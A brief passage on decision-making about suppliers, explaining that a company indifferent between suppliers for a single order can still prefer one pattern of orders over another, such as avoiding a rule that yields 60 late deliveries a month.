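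That leaves a range of weights within which the company has no reason to prefer either supplier for a single order. It may still clearly prefer one pattern of orders over another. A manager who can't say whether A or B is better for one order may easily reject a rule that produces 60 late deliveries a month.
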